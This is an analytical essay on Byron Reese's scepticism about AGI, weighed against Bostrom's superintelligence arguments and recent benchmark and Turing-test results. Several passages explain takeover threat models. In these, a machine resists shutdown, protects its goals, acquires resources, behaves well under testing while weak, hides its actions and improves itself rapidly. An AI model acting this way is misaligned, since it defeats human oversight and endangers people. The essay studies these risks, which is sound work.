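# Byron Reese on superintelligence and the fear that AI will end humanity

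## The warnings about superintelligence and what Reese has said about them

Byron Reese is an American technology entrepreneur, author and futurist who doubts that machines will reach general intelligence and expects AI to leave people better off. He was chief executive of GigaOm, a technology research company, and hosted its podcast Voices in AI. His guests' views ranged from "beaming techno-optimism to dark dystopian despair", according to GigaOm's *About Voices in AI Podcast*. His book *The Fourth Age* (2018) presents AI and robotics as the start of a fourth great change in human life, after those brought by fire, by farming, and by the wheel and writing. *Stories, Dice, and Rocks That Think* (2022) ends with a part on computers, and *We Are Agora* (2023) treats humanity as one living superorganism. When Danaylov interviewed him for *Byron Reese on Stories, Dice and Rocks That Think* (2022),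 Reese was running JJ Kent, a company that uses AI to create consumer products.

Reese is optimistic about AI, but the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each warned that AI more capable than people could end humanity.

### Terms

Narrow AI is a program that does one kind of task, such as playing chess or spotting spam. In *Friend or foe* (2018), an essay for LSE Business Review, Reese gives the example of a program that learns to recognise cats from photographs that people have labelled. It can recognise only cats, and the programmers must start again to teach it to recognise dogs.

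Reese uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI that is as versatile as a person, creative and able to teach itself new skills. In *Is an AGI Possible?*, an excerpt from *The Fourth Age*, Reese (2018) also requires social and emotional intelligence and true originality. He argues there that ten thousand narrow programs wired together would not be an AGI, because intelligence lies in using what one knows from old tasks to do a new one. He is not wholly consistent about how smart an AGI must be. Early in the LSE essay, an AGI is as smart as a human, but later it is smarter than one.

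That slip matters a little, since the warnings are mostly about superintelligence, which goes beyond AGI. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in machine intelligence that occurs when AI systems improve AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good put forward the idea in 1965. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

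### What Musk, Hawking and Bostrom warned of

Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He was referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. Musk also called AI "our greatest existential threat" and, according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, gave $10 million for research into the danger.

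Hawking said in 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that a machine might redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution holds people back. Reese's LSE essay quotes another of Hawking's lines from that year, that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The quotation stops before Hawking's condition, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". With that condition, the line is more a call for research than a prediction.

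Bostrom supplied the argument behind such remarks in *Superintelligence* (2014). It begins with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at finding means to ends, which does not determine what those ends are. A brilliant machine could have the sole final goal of increasing the number of paperclips in the world. It is also hard to give a machine the right goal. As Reese's guest on Gigaom's *Voices in AI* (2017), Bostrom pointed out that a programmer can define success at chess as 1 point for a win, half a point for a draw and 0 for a loss, but nobody can define happiness or justice that way.

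Bostrom also argues for what he calls instrumental convergence. An agent will usually be better able to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it stays switched on, keeps its goals from being altered, improves its own abilities and acquires resources. So a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could still have reason to avoid shutdown and to take things that people need. Bostrom told Martin Ford, for the interview collection *Architects of Intelligence*, that he fears an AGI would very competently pursue an objective that differs from what people want. He does not expect it to resent its makers or rebel.

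The last part of the argument concerns how quickly AI could improve. Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. While people do the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work itself, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next, and growth is exponential if the difficulty stays constant. If the difficulty rises steeply enough, growth slows instead, so the outcome depends on the difficulty, which nobody had measured in 2014. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, was less likely than a quicker one, and that a fast takeoff might take only days or hours. A system with the wrong goals might also behave well while it was weak, so good conduct in testing would prove little.

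Bostrom told Reese that people normally learn from accidents, as when car crashes led us to invent seat belts, but that with an existential risk "you really only get one chance".

This argument is conditional, and critics have sometimes attacked a stronger one. In his review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis took Bostrom to claim that intelligence is potentially infinite and could yield "virtual omnipotence". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, points out in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom claims neither. The argument requires only that a machine be so far ahead of people that they cannot stop it.

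Musk's and Bostrom's approaches to superintelligence have since changed. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. According to Axios' *Shield your eyes* (2025), he said in September 2025 that AI might be smarter than any single human as soon as the following year, and probably smarter than all humans together by the 2030s. Bostrom now compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if a superintelligence cured ageing. Launching it would then lengthen their expected lives as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%. For many settings of his fuller model, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment.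 Because the calculation leaves out the future generations whose loss was the main concern of the 2014 book, Bostrom has changed the question he is asking at least as much as he has changed his mind.

### The puzzle that opens *The Fourth Age*

Reese starts his book with a disagreement. Musk, Hawking and the Microsoft founder Bill Gates fear that AI may threaten human survival. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Pedro Domingos find the idea so far-fetched that it hardly deserves a rebuttal. All six are clever and well informed. According to Diana's (2018) post on *The Fourth Age*, Reese concludes that the two groups differ in what they believe rather than in what they know.

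The LSE essay lists five questions on which the beliefs divide:

- how far off is a machine that learns without supervision
- how quickly an AGI would advance
- how complex intelligence is
- how special humans are
- whether narrow AI is a first step towards AGI at all

In Squirro's *The Fourth Age*, a podcast interview, Reese reduces the matter to whether people are machines. If they are, he says, someday somebody will build a mechanical person whose capability will double every two years, and if they are not, no machine can ever do what a person does. Reese recalls that 97 of 100 podcast guests thought general intelligence was possible, while only about 20% of the general audiences he speaks to think they are machines. These numbers are rough, since in the 2018 book excerpt he remembered six or seven doubters among some seventy guests, rather than three in 100.

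This explanation is persuasive about why people disagree over whether AGI will come, but much less so about why some of them are afraid. If nearly everyone in the field thinks AGI is possible, that belief cannot be what separates the worried from the unworried within the field. Domingos is also an awkward case, because he is not afraid but holds a belief that the LSE essay attributes to the worried camp. That essay, which names the computer scientist Oren Etzioni in place of Domingos, says the worried believe intelligence may follow from a few simple laws. Reese told Wiltz (2018), in *Who's Afraid of General AI?*, an interview for the magazine Design News, that Domingos believes in a "master algorithm" from which general intelligence would follow.

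Bostrom and Domingos must disagree about something else, most plausibly what goals such a machine would have and whether people could correct it. Reese asks about neither in his five questions.

Reese also told Wiltz that nobody who says AI will take over the world works in the field. That claim was too strong even in 2018. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was already warning of "species-ending problems", as quoted in the *Superintelligence FAQ*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the guest on the first episode of Voices in AI, signed a 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

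### How sure Reese is

Reese's published statements on AGI have become firmer over time, though not steadily. *The Fourth Age* treats the possibility of AGI as an open question and leaves readers to decide. In the excerpt, he says "we don't know" how to build one. A few months later he gave Wiltz his own opinion. He called the idea that people could engineer human intelligence a "tenuous proposition", thought that an AGI would have to evolve if it could exist at all, and saw no evidence that this would happen. But he added, "That isn't to say I disbelieve it."

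By 2022 Danaylov was describing Reese as "techno-optimist but AI-skeptic". The description fits what Reese said in the Squirro interview, which dates from before the release of *We Are Agora*. He put himself "in the no camp" on whether general intelligence is possible, and answered "Absolutely" when the interviewer checked. He also said that *The Fourth Age* was not trying to convince anybody of anything, so the book's neutrality was a choice about how to write it, and Reese may have had a view all along.

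In later appearances, Reese turns from whether AGI is possible to whether people should worry. According to its summary, The Futurists' *The Emergent Future* (2023), a podcast episode that covered superintelligence and the dispute between AI "doomers" and accelerationists, explains why humanity will be all right. The full title of *Worried about AI?*, a 2024 episode of the online retail podcast Unpacking the Digital Shelf, describes Reese as "93% Sure You Don't Have to Be". The episode's summary does not explain the number, which might be a considered probability or a joke, so it is no basis for attributing a forecast to Reese. Even a literal 93% would leave a 7% chance of disaster, which would be more than enough for Bostrom's argument for starting safety work early. He told Reese in 2017 that this argument does not depend very sensitively on the exact odds.

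### Reese and Bostrom in conversation

Reese interviewed Bostrom for the sixth episode of Voices in AI, released in autumn 2017, and opened by calling Bostrom's forecast "a pretty bold claim". He argued that his smartphone showed no sign of being on a path to sapience, and that the only human-level intelligence we know of comes with a brain and a consciousness that we do not understand. Bostrom replied that the brain itself is the evidence, because three pounds of biological matter achieve human-level intelligence. He said that engineers might match it by copying the brain or by some purely synthetic route, and that there is no reason to think the human level is anywhere near the maximum.

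Reese then pressed Bostrom on consciousness and on the Chinese room, John Searle's 1980 thought experiment about following rules without understanding. Bostrom thought a machine's performance was separate from its consciousness, because a machine that felt nothing could still have enormous effects on the world.

Reese mostly asked questions about the danger. He distinguished deliberate misuse, accidental misuse and a machine with goals contrary to human ones, and asked Bostrom which of them worried him. Bostrom said all three, but that the machine's goals had to come first, because who directs a superintelligence matters only if someone can direct it. Reese asked whether the chance of catastrophe was small or large, and Bostrom answered "somewhere in between". Reese then asked what people who dismiss the subject get wrong. Bostrom said that anyone who puts the chance of human-level AI in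 the next several centuries at practically zero is overconfident, and cited surveys in which the median expert gave even odds of it by 2040 or 2050. Reese did not contest the separation of intelligence from goals, the drive for resources or the fast takeoff, but his job as host was to draw Bostrom out, so his silence does not mean he agreed.

Reese comes close to the subject twice in his own writing. In the LSE essay he describes an AGI that improves itself by the day, then the hour, then the minute, until it is as far ahead of people as people are ahead of ants. He contrasts this with the view that the idea is "little more than a tired science fiction trope", and that anyone who expects a spiral into omniscience misunderstands intelligence. He presents this as the opinion of one camp and does not say that he shares it. The objection also does not apply to Bostrom, who does not predict omniscience.

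In the other passage, from the book excerpt, Reese writes that humans rule the planet only because they are the smartest thing on it, and he asks what will happen if they become the second-smartest "by an embarrassingly large margin". He then turns to meaning, where a reader of Bostrom would expect him to discuss who would be in control. He suspects that people will fall back on consciousness because they experience and enjoy a world that machines can only measure. He illustrates this with a Zen story in which a man hanging from a vine between two tigers picks a strawberry and finds it the best he has ever tasted. This is a thoughtful answer to the question of what humans are for, but it does not address the danger from smarter machines.

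Readers therefore have to piece together Reese's case against the warnings from arguments he made for other purposes. Most of these concern Bostrom's assumption that a computer can reach general intelligence.

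## Whether computers can reach general intelligence

Reese sets out the arguments for and against AGI in *The Case Against a General AI in 2019*, an essay from December 2018. Despite its title, he does not say which side is right, and he ends with questions for the reader. The essay is mostly about what computers are, which experiments are unlikely to settle. He had described his own doubts to Wiltz four months earlier, in an interview largely about what computers will be able to do, and researchers have since tested some of what he said.

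### The brain as a machine

The case for AGI starts from the assumption that the brain is a machine, so the mind is too. Reese takes it from Hawking, who saw "no deep difference" between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can. If nothing happens outside the laws of physics, whatever makes people intelligent obeys those laws, and engineers can eventually build an intelligent machine. *The Case For and Against AGI* (2018), an excerpt Reese published from the book, calls Hawking a monist for this reason, meaning someone who thinks the universe contains only one kind of stuff.

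A thought experiment supports the assumption. Suppose engineers built a mechanical neuron that worked exactly like a living one, and then built the rest of the brain in the same way. With a powerful enough scanner, they could copy your brain down to the atom, and it would be hard to deny that the copy had your intelligence. Anyone who did would have to claim that some part of the brain defies physics, and neuroscientists have never found such a part. Even if one existed, it might not be the source of intelligence, or it might not be the only possible source.

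The thought experiment doesn't show that a computer could have general intelligence, because an atom-by-atom copy of a brain is a machine but not a computer running a program. To reach that conclusion, we must also assume that what matters about a neuron is how its outputs depend on its inputs, which software could reproduce. Searle rejected that assumption. He agreed that brains are machines and that some machines can therefore think, but he denied that running the right program could be enough to produce a mind. So a person can accept everything else in the case for AGI so far and still accept Searle's argument, which Reese presents as part of the case against it.

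### Symbols without understanding

The case against AGI begins with the claim that a computer can only manipulate abstract symbols in memory, with no idea whether the words it puts out are about "coffee beans or cholera". Reese warns against saying that a computer "sees" a wrong password and "understands" that someone is breaking in, since nobody thinks a lawn sprinkler sees anything when its sensor detects dry soil.

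Reese's example is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning each statement into a question, so that someone who typed that nobody liked them would be asked why they thought so. People confided in it even though they knew it was a program. Weizenbaum turned against his creation, arguing that when a computer prints "I understand" there is no "I" and no understanding.

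Reese then tells his version of the Chinese room. A librarian who knows no Chinese sits in a sealed room with thousands of books. A Chinese speaker outside slides a question in Chinese under the door. The librarian finds its first symbol in one book, which sends him to another book for the next symbol, and so on until the last book tells him which symbols to copy out as a reply. The Chinese speaker finds the reply witty and profound, but the librarian understands neither the question nor the reply. Searle concluded that a programmed computer, like an adding machine, understands nothing.

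One answer, usually called the systems reply, is that the librarian is only part of the room, and the whole system of man and books understands Chinese. Reese responds by having the librarian memorise every book and answer instantly. The whole system is then inside his head, yet he still cannot tell whether he is writing about dishwater or doorbells. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the books or the walls supply the missing understanding, but it is weaker against someone who thinks understanding belongs to the process the librarian carries out. That person can say that two sets of abilities now share one brain, and that questioning the librarian in English tests only one of them. The story also relies on our intuitions about a man who has memorised enough rules to discuss anything, which is far beyond what any person could do.

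Reese calls the other reply "quacks like a duck". On this view, if the room answers questions in Chinese as well as a Chinese speaker would, it understands Chinese, and it makes no sense to say otherwise. He attributes this view to Alan Turing, who asked in 1950 whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do.

Defending the possibility of AGI requires neither reply, because Reese defines AGI by what it can do. The Chinese room thought experiment assumes a machine that answers every question brilliantly and is about whether anything in it understands, so it cannot show that nobody will build such a machine. To reach that conclusion, Reese has to add that it is hard to imagine true intelligence without any understanding, and he gives no separate argument for this.

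The same gap affects the three yes/no questions at the end of the essay. Reese asks whether the Chinese room thinks, whether the room or the librarian understands Chinese, and whether a machine could get "the juice". The term is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's name for whatever makes a trapped animal desperate to escape, when a trapped robot merely works through a list of steps. Brooks is sure that the juice is purely physical, and Reese tells readers who think there is no such thing to count their answer as a yes. The more often someone answers yes, Reese writes, the more likely it is that we will build an AGI, and most of his podcast guests would say yes to all three.

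The questions are a fair way to find out what someone believes about minds, which suits Reese's view that beliefs divide the two camps. But they forecast technology poorly, because someone could answer no to the first two and still expect machines to outperform people at everything.

### What Reese himself doubted

The doubts Reese described to Wiltz are easier to test, and the main one concerns transfer learning. In machine learning, the term covers methods for adapting a program trained on one task to another, usually with some further training. Reese means the human ability to apply what was learned in one task to another with no new training, which he called "the whole ball of wax".

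Reese asked Wiltz to imagine a trout in a river and an identical trout in a bottle of formaldehyde in a laboratory. The two fish weigh the same, but they are at different temperatures and probably differ in colour. A person could answer 40 or 50 questions like these immediately, without ever having compared two such fish, because people combine what they know about water, animals and laboratories. A trout has perhaps a thousand attributes, and Reese thought there were too many possible combinations for a machine to learn them from examples. "I don't think you can machine learn your way to transfer learning," he said.

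The book's argument about ten thousand narrow programs depends on the same ability, which would let a machine take on what Reese calls "new task 10,001". He compared the AI of 2018 to a zombie, which will never go to night school, and AGI to Einstein, who can learn new things easily.

Reese also had doubts about copying the brain. The nematode worm has 302 neurons, and the OpenWorm project has tried to reproduce its behaviour by modelling them in software. Reese told Wiltz that after 20 years the people on the project did not even know whether this was possible. (OpenWorm began in 2011; 20 years was roughly the time since biologists had sequenced the worm's genome.) He took the difficulty as a sign that nobody knows how a brain encodes a thought, and that a single neuron may be as complex as a supercomputer. He therefore thought that an AGI would have to evolve.

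OpenWorm is good evidence that a list of neurons and their connections does not tell you how a brain works. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because the programs that have improved most since 2018 do not copy any brain. Even if nobody ever gets a convincing worm out of 302 simulated neurons, that would show only that one approach is hard. Reese included this point in the case for AGI, allowing that there might be another way to achieve intelligence.

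His contrast between evolving and engineering also leaves out how language models are made. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Training gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output improves. Like evolution, it can produce an ability that engineers could not have designed by hand, which is the feature of evolution that Reese was relying on. He added that an AGI would have to "iterate itself", which bears on how fast such a machine might improve.

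### What the podcast guests thought

Reese reported his guests' answers to two different questions about AGI. In the book, he wrote that only six or seven of about seventy guests thought AGI was impossible. He told Wiltz that when he asked guests whether it was possible with "all the techniques we now have", most said no. Most guests expected somebody to build an AGI one day, but thought that better narrow AI would never turn into one and that a completely different method would be needed.

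The guests were about half right on the second point. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper about the foundation's newest test of AI, describes two stages of development since then. From 2019 to 2024, developers mostly made language models larger and trained them on more text. Models made this way stayed poor at unfamiliar puzzles, and the latest of them still were in March 2026. Performance improved when developers had models work through a problem at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. So a new technique was needed, as the guests had said, but developers added it to their existing language models, which was a much smaller change than most of the guests expected.

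### The Turing test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell. In the December essay, Reese correctly predicted that no machine would pass in 2019. He added that no candidate he had tried got past his opening question, "What is bigger, a nickel or the sun?" This is plausible for chatbots of that time. No program ever won the grand prize in the Loebner Prize, the best-known annual contest of this kind, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

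In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each judge chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system at once, on a split screen, and then chose the one they thought was human. Some of the models had instructions to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and does not know very much.

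Over 1,023 games, judges picked GPT-4.5 in this role as the human 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. When the models were told only to convince the judge that they were human, the rates fell to 36% and 38%. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention. Judges took it for the human in 23% of its games, some because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

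Five minutes is short, and the judges were not experts. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises an earlier GPT-4 experiment by the same researchers on such grounds, and also argues that a machine should never beat the people it is imitating. A perfect imitation would score 50%. Judges who choose the machine 73% of the time, as they did with GPT-4.5, can tell the two apart but mistake which is which. GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than the actual people did, so LLaMa, at 56%, came closer to being indistinguishable from a person.

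Even so, the result shows that Reese's opening question is obsolete. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and one of their most reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness did not know something, so a machine taking the test in 2025 had to avoid showing too much knowledge.

It also counts against Reese's 2018 remark to Wiltz that you can't necessarily "just ingest everything that's ever been written" and get a machine that passes the Turing test. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in roughly that way, with added training on feedback.

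### Unfamiliar tasks

Passing for human in a chat does not show that a machine can do task 10,001. Language models can now answer the trout questions correctly, but that does not show it either, because the text they learned from is full of fish, rivers and laboratories. A better test would use tasks that the training could not have covered.

ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt at such a test, made up of small video games invented by the foundation's designers. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The score compares the number of moves the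 player needs with the number needed by people who were also new to the game, so trying everything at random scores badly.

When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored under 1%. In line with Reese's view, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper concluded that an AI's ability to reason seemed tied to the subjects it had been trained on, whereas a person's is not.

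That gap closed within months. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

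The two setups differ in how much of its reasoning the model keeps. On the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. The effect can be very large. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because it gives no hints about the games and people don't forget their thoughts between moves either. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to manage on it.

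GPT-6 Astra finished the games and, with its reasoning retained, needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In its notes, it recorded the objects, rules and next steps in a compact shorthand it had made up for the game it was playing. This is close to what Reese thought machine learning could not deliver.

Some of the gain may still come from practice. The foundation suspects that developers' models had been trained on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour codes for them without being given the codes. Companies also had several months to train models on the new kind of game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, called the result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability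 is. He expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, since the games in its tests have fixed rules and definite goals.

Mathematics offers another kind of evidence, because practice on old problems does not supply the answer to an open one. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a proof that came through Anthropic's model Claude and is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reese wrote in 2018 that narrow AI could not teach itself anything it had not been programmed to do, but nobody could have programmed Claude with a proof that no one had found. Reese also told Wiltz that machines "can do math very fast and that's it", though he presumably meant arithmetic.

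A computer can tell whether an attempt at a proof or a game has succeeded, but it can't do this for many of the things people do. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. Reese's definition of AGI also requires social and emotional intelligence, so a machine like this does not yet meet it. However, it has passed several of the points at which he expected machines to stop.

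### Whether anything understands

These results don't affect Searle's argument, because he granted from the start that the room's answers might be perfect. Someone who said in 2018 that the room understands nothing can still say that Claude and Astra understand nothing.

Much depends on what "understanding" means. In one sense, understanding a game means having a model of its objects and rules that lets you predict what will happen and plan what to do. Astra's notes are good evidence of that kind of understanding, so Reese goes too far in his case against AGI when he says that computers "know nothing". In another sense, understanding requires someone for whom the symbols mean something, and perhaps some experience of what they refer to. A test score cannot show whether a computer has this second kind of understanding.

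The case against AGI depends on the second kind of understanding being necessary for the abilities that make up general intelligence. Each new ability machines gain makes that harder to believe. Either they can do these things without understanding, or they have come to understand, and in both cases a lack of understanding isn't holding them back. A defender might reply that Astra's trouble with what users want is the kind of failure we should expect from a machine that understands nothing. That would at least be a claim about performance, so a later model's performance could disprove it.

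## Whether such a machine would improve itself rapidly or act against people

Reese's reasons for staying calm about an AI takeover come mostly from *The Fourth Age* and his interview with Wiltz, both from 2018. Most of these reasons describe AI as it was then, so they can go out of date, unlike the Chinese room argument.

### Volition

In the book excerpt, Reese writes that narrow AI "has no volition". In his Gigaom interview with Bostrom, he listed as one danger a machine that "somehow gets a will or volition of its own". On this view, a machine would have to acquire volition before it could act against people.

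Bostrom's argument requires only that a machine has a goal, in the sense that a chess program has the goal of winning, and is very good at finding ways to reach it. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, compares such a machine to a bulldozer with its throttle wedged forward by a shoe. The bulldozer can wreck a city without feeling anything. People can stop a bulldozer, but a superintelligence would be harder to stop because it would also be good at getting round whatever they tried.

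Such a machine could also harm people without disliking them. Hawking made this point in his last book, in a passage that the newsletter Obsolete quotes. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may have nothing against ants, but the project will still drown any ants in the valley it floods.

The objection that a machine understands nothing does not answer Bostrom, because a machine that could outplan people would be just as dangerous without understanding in Searle's sense. Bengio told Reese on Gigaom's podcast in 2017 that some forms of intelligence need no consciousness, and imagined an encyclopedia that could answer any question but had no sense of self. But he thought a robot would need to know how to avoid damage. Engineers might therefore give a machine a kind of self-preservation for practical reasons, without meaning to give it a will.

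Reese could make a better argument, based on competence. To take over, a machine would have to persuade people, hide what it was doing, get money and computers, and deal with people's responses. It could practise very little of this beforehand. A program that cannot apply what it learned from one task to another cannot carry out such a plan, whatever its goal. A chess program, for example, can only play chess. If narrow AI only ever becomes better narrow AI, as Reese said most of his guests believed, it will never be able to carry out a plan like this.

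Bostrom could accept all of this, since his warning is about superintelligence. But the argument is reassuring only while machines remain incompetent, and they have since learned to play unfamiliar games that nobody explained to them. A dangerous machine might also fall short of AGI as Reese defines it. He quotes the historian Jacques Barzun, who said we would know we had the real thing "when a computer makes an ironic answer", but a machine could fail that test and still do a great deal of damage.

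### Building AGI by accident

Reese told Wiltz that "almost nobody" was working on AGI and that big companies were spending all their money on narrow AI. He concluded that people who worry about AGI must fear that somebody will build it by accident. In that scenario, a company working on narrow AI might stumble on the few simple rules behind intelligence, point its program at the internet and let it work out the rest.

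He connected this fear with Domingos's "master algorithm". Fast Forward Labs' *Interview with Pedro Domingos* (2015) describes this as the hypothesis that a "single, universal learning algorithm" could derive all knowledge from data. Domingos divides machine learning into five schools, including neural networks and evolutionary algorithms, and challenges researchers to unify them. That is a deliberate research programme, so it is an odd example of an accident. Domingos doesn't think researchers have finished it, and he explains what is still missing in the Eye on A.I. podcast episode *Can AI Ever Reach AGI?* (2025).

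Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a master algorithm or an accident of this kind. He told Reese that faster computers, more data and better algorithms would together be enough, though how much better the algorithms had to be was an open question. He expects people to get the machine's goal wrong, even if they build the machine itself on purpose.

Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta among the companies that now have building AGI as a stated goal. "Almost nobody" may have been a fair count of the people trying to build it in August 2018, but OpenAI had published a charter about building AGI safely that April.

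Part of the scenario Reese found unlikely has also happened, since language models trained on much of the internet's text are considerably more general than "better narrow AI" suggests.

### Robots

Reese passed on to Wiltz a joke that if the robots ever rise up, people can just wait 15 minutes and the robots' batteries will be dead. He thought robots were "so primitive" that it was easy to see what they could and couldn't do.

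In the same answer, however, he suggested counting software as a kind of robot. An automatic bookkeeper is software, but it replaces human labour just as a robot beekeeper does. The joke doesn't work for the bookkeeper, which runs in a data centre and has no battery to run down. Bengio had already told Reese that he expected software to progress faster than physical robots, because many copies of a program can run at once and learn from millions or even billions of people.

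Software can also affect the world without a body. Torres points out that a superintelligence could act through any electronic device it can reach, from laboratory equipment to the global economy. The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who posted a design to an internet forum and became a billionaire.

Nakamoto still needed other people to run the computers, and so would a machine, because someone has to maintain the power stations and make the chips. Until robots can do that work, a machine that got rid of people would soon stop running. Reese's point about primitive robots is therefore a reason to doubt that software could replace humanity soon, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could do serious harm, or get people to do physical work for it by paying or tricking them.

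### Who gives the warnings

Like Russell, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was an exception to Reese's claim that nobody who predicts an AI takeover works in the field. The 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes him calling superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy discussed its dangers in Singularity Weblog's *Roman Yampolskiy on Artificial Superintelligence* (2015) and was later a guest on Reese's podcast, Voices in AI.

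Reese could reply that Russell and Legg said AI might take over, and that he meant people who say it will. That would defend his claim, but the claim would no longer count against Bostrom, who also says only that AI might take over.

As evidence about the field, Reese cited his airline's telephone system, which failed to recognise his frequent flyer number half the time. He said people who work in AI just want a machine that can tell "eight", "H" and "A" apart. He had made the same complaint to Bengio in 2017. Bengio answered that companies were only beginning to use machine learning in such systems, and that some of the systems were "not smart at all". The telephone system was therefore a poor guide to what researchers could already do, and especially to what they expected.

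More people in the field have since given warnings. In the 2017 interview, Bengio said AGI would "certainly" come, but his worries were about jobs. According to GZERO Media, he later had an "epiphany of sorts" and came to believe that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, left Google in 2023 and began to warn about the technology he had helped create. *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying that "we're toast" unless people make AI systems that really care about them. Hinton also believes that today's systems are conscious, but the danger doesn't depend on whether they are.

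Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where he researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. In September 2026 he put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). This was a personal estimate, and he judged current models to be low-risk. Experts can be wrong, and Domingos and Ng are experts too, but critics can no longer dismiss the warnings as coming from outsiders.

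### An AGI that "iterates itself"

Reese offered as a reason for doubt that an AGI "will have to iterate itself", but a system that builds a better version of itself, which then builds a better one, is close to what Good meant by an intelligence explosion. If Reese is right that an AGI can only come about this way, the process Bostrom fears would already be under way when the AGI arrived. Its makers would also understand it poorly, since they would not have designed it.

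Reese can reply that iteration need not be fast. Evolution iterates, and it took billions of years to produce people. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner.

The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives the example of an AI that initially makes one breakthrough in AI research every nine days and becomes about 10% faster with each one. If each wait is a tenth shorter than the one before, the waits are 9 days, 8.1 days, 7.3 days and so on. They never add up to more than 90 days, however many there are, so the AI is making a breakthrough every second before the 90 days are over. The FAQ accepts that some physical limit would stop this process. The speedup could also fail much earlier if each breakthrough takes about 11% more work than the last, because the extra work would cancel the extra speed and the AI would keep making one every nine days. The result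 therefore depends heavily on Bostrom's second quantity, the difficulty of further improvement.

Torres argues that AI differs from other technologies because an AI can build a better AI, whereas a car can't build a better car. This slightly overstates the difference, since some earlier machines did help make their successors. The Chinese journalist 鲍 reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has compared today's AI-assisted research to using steam engines to make the next generation of steam engines. But engineers still designed those engines, which never improved explosively. AI would be different if it took over the designing as well.

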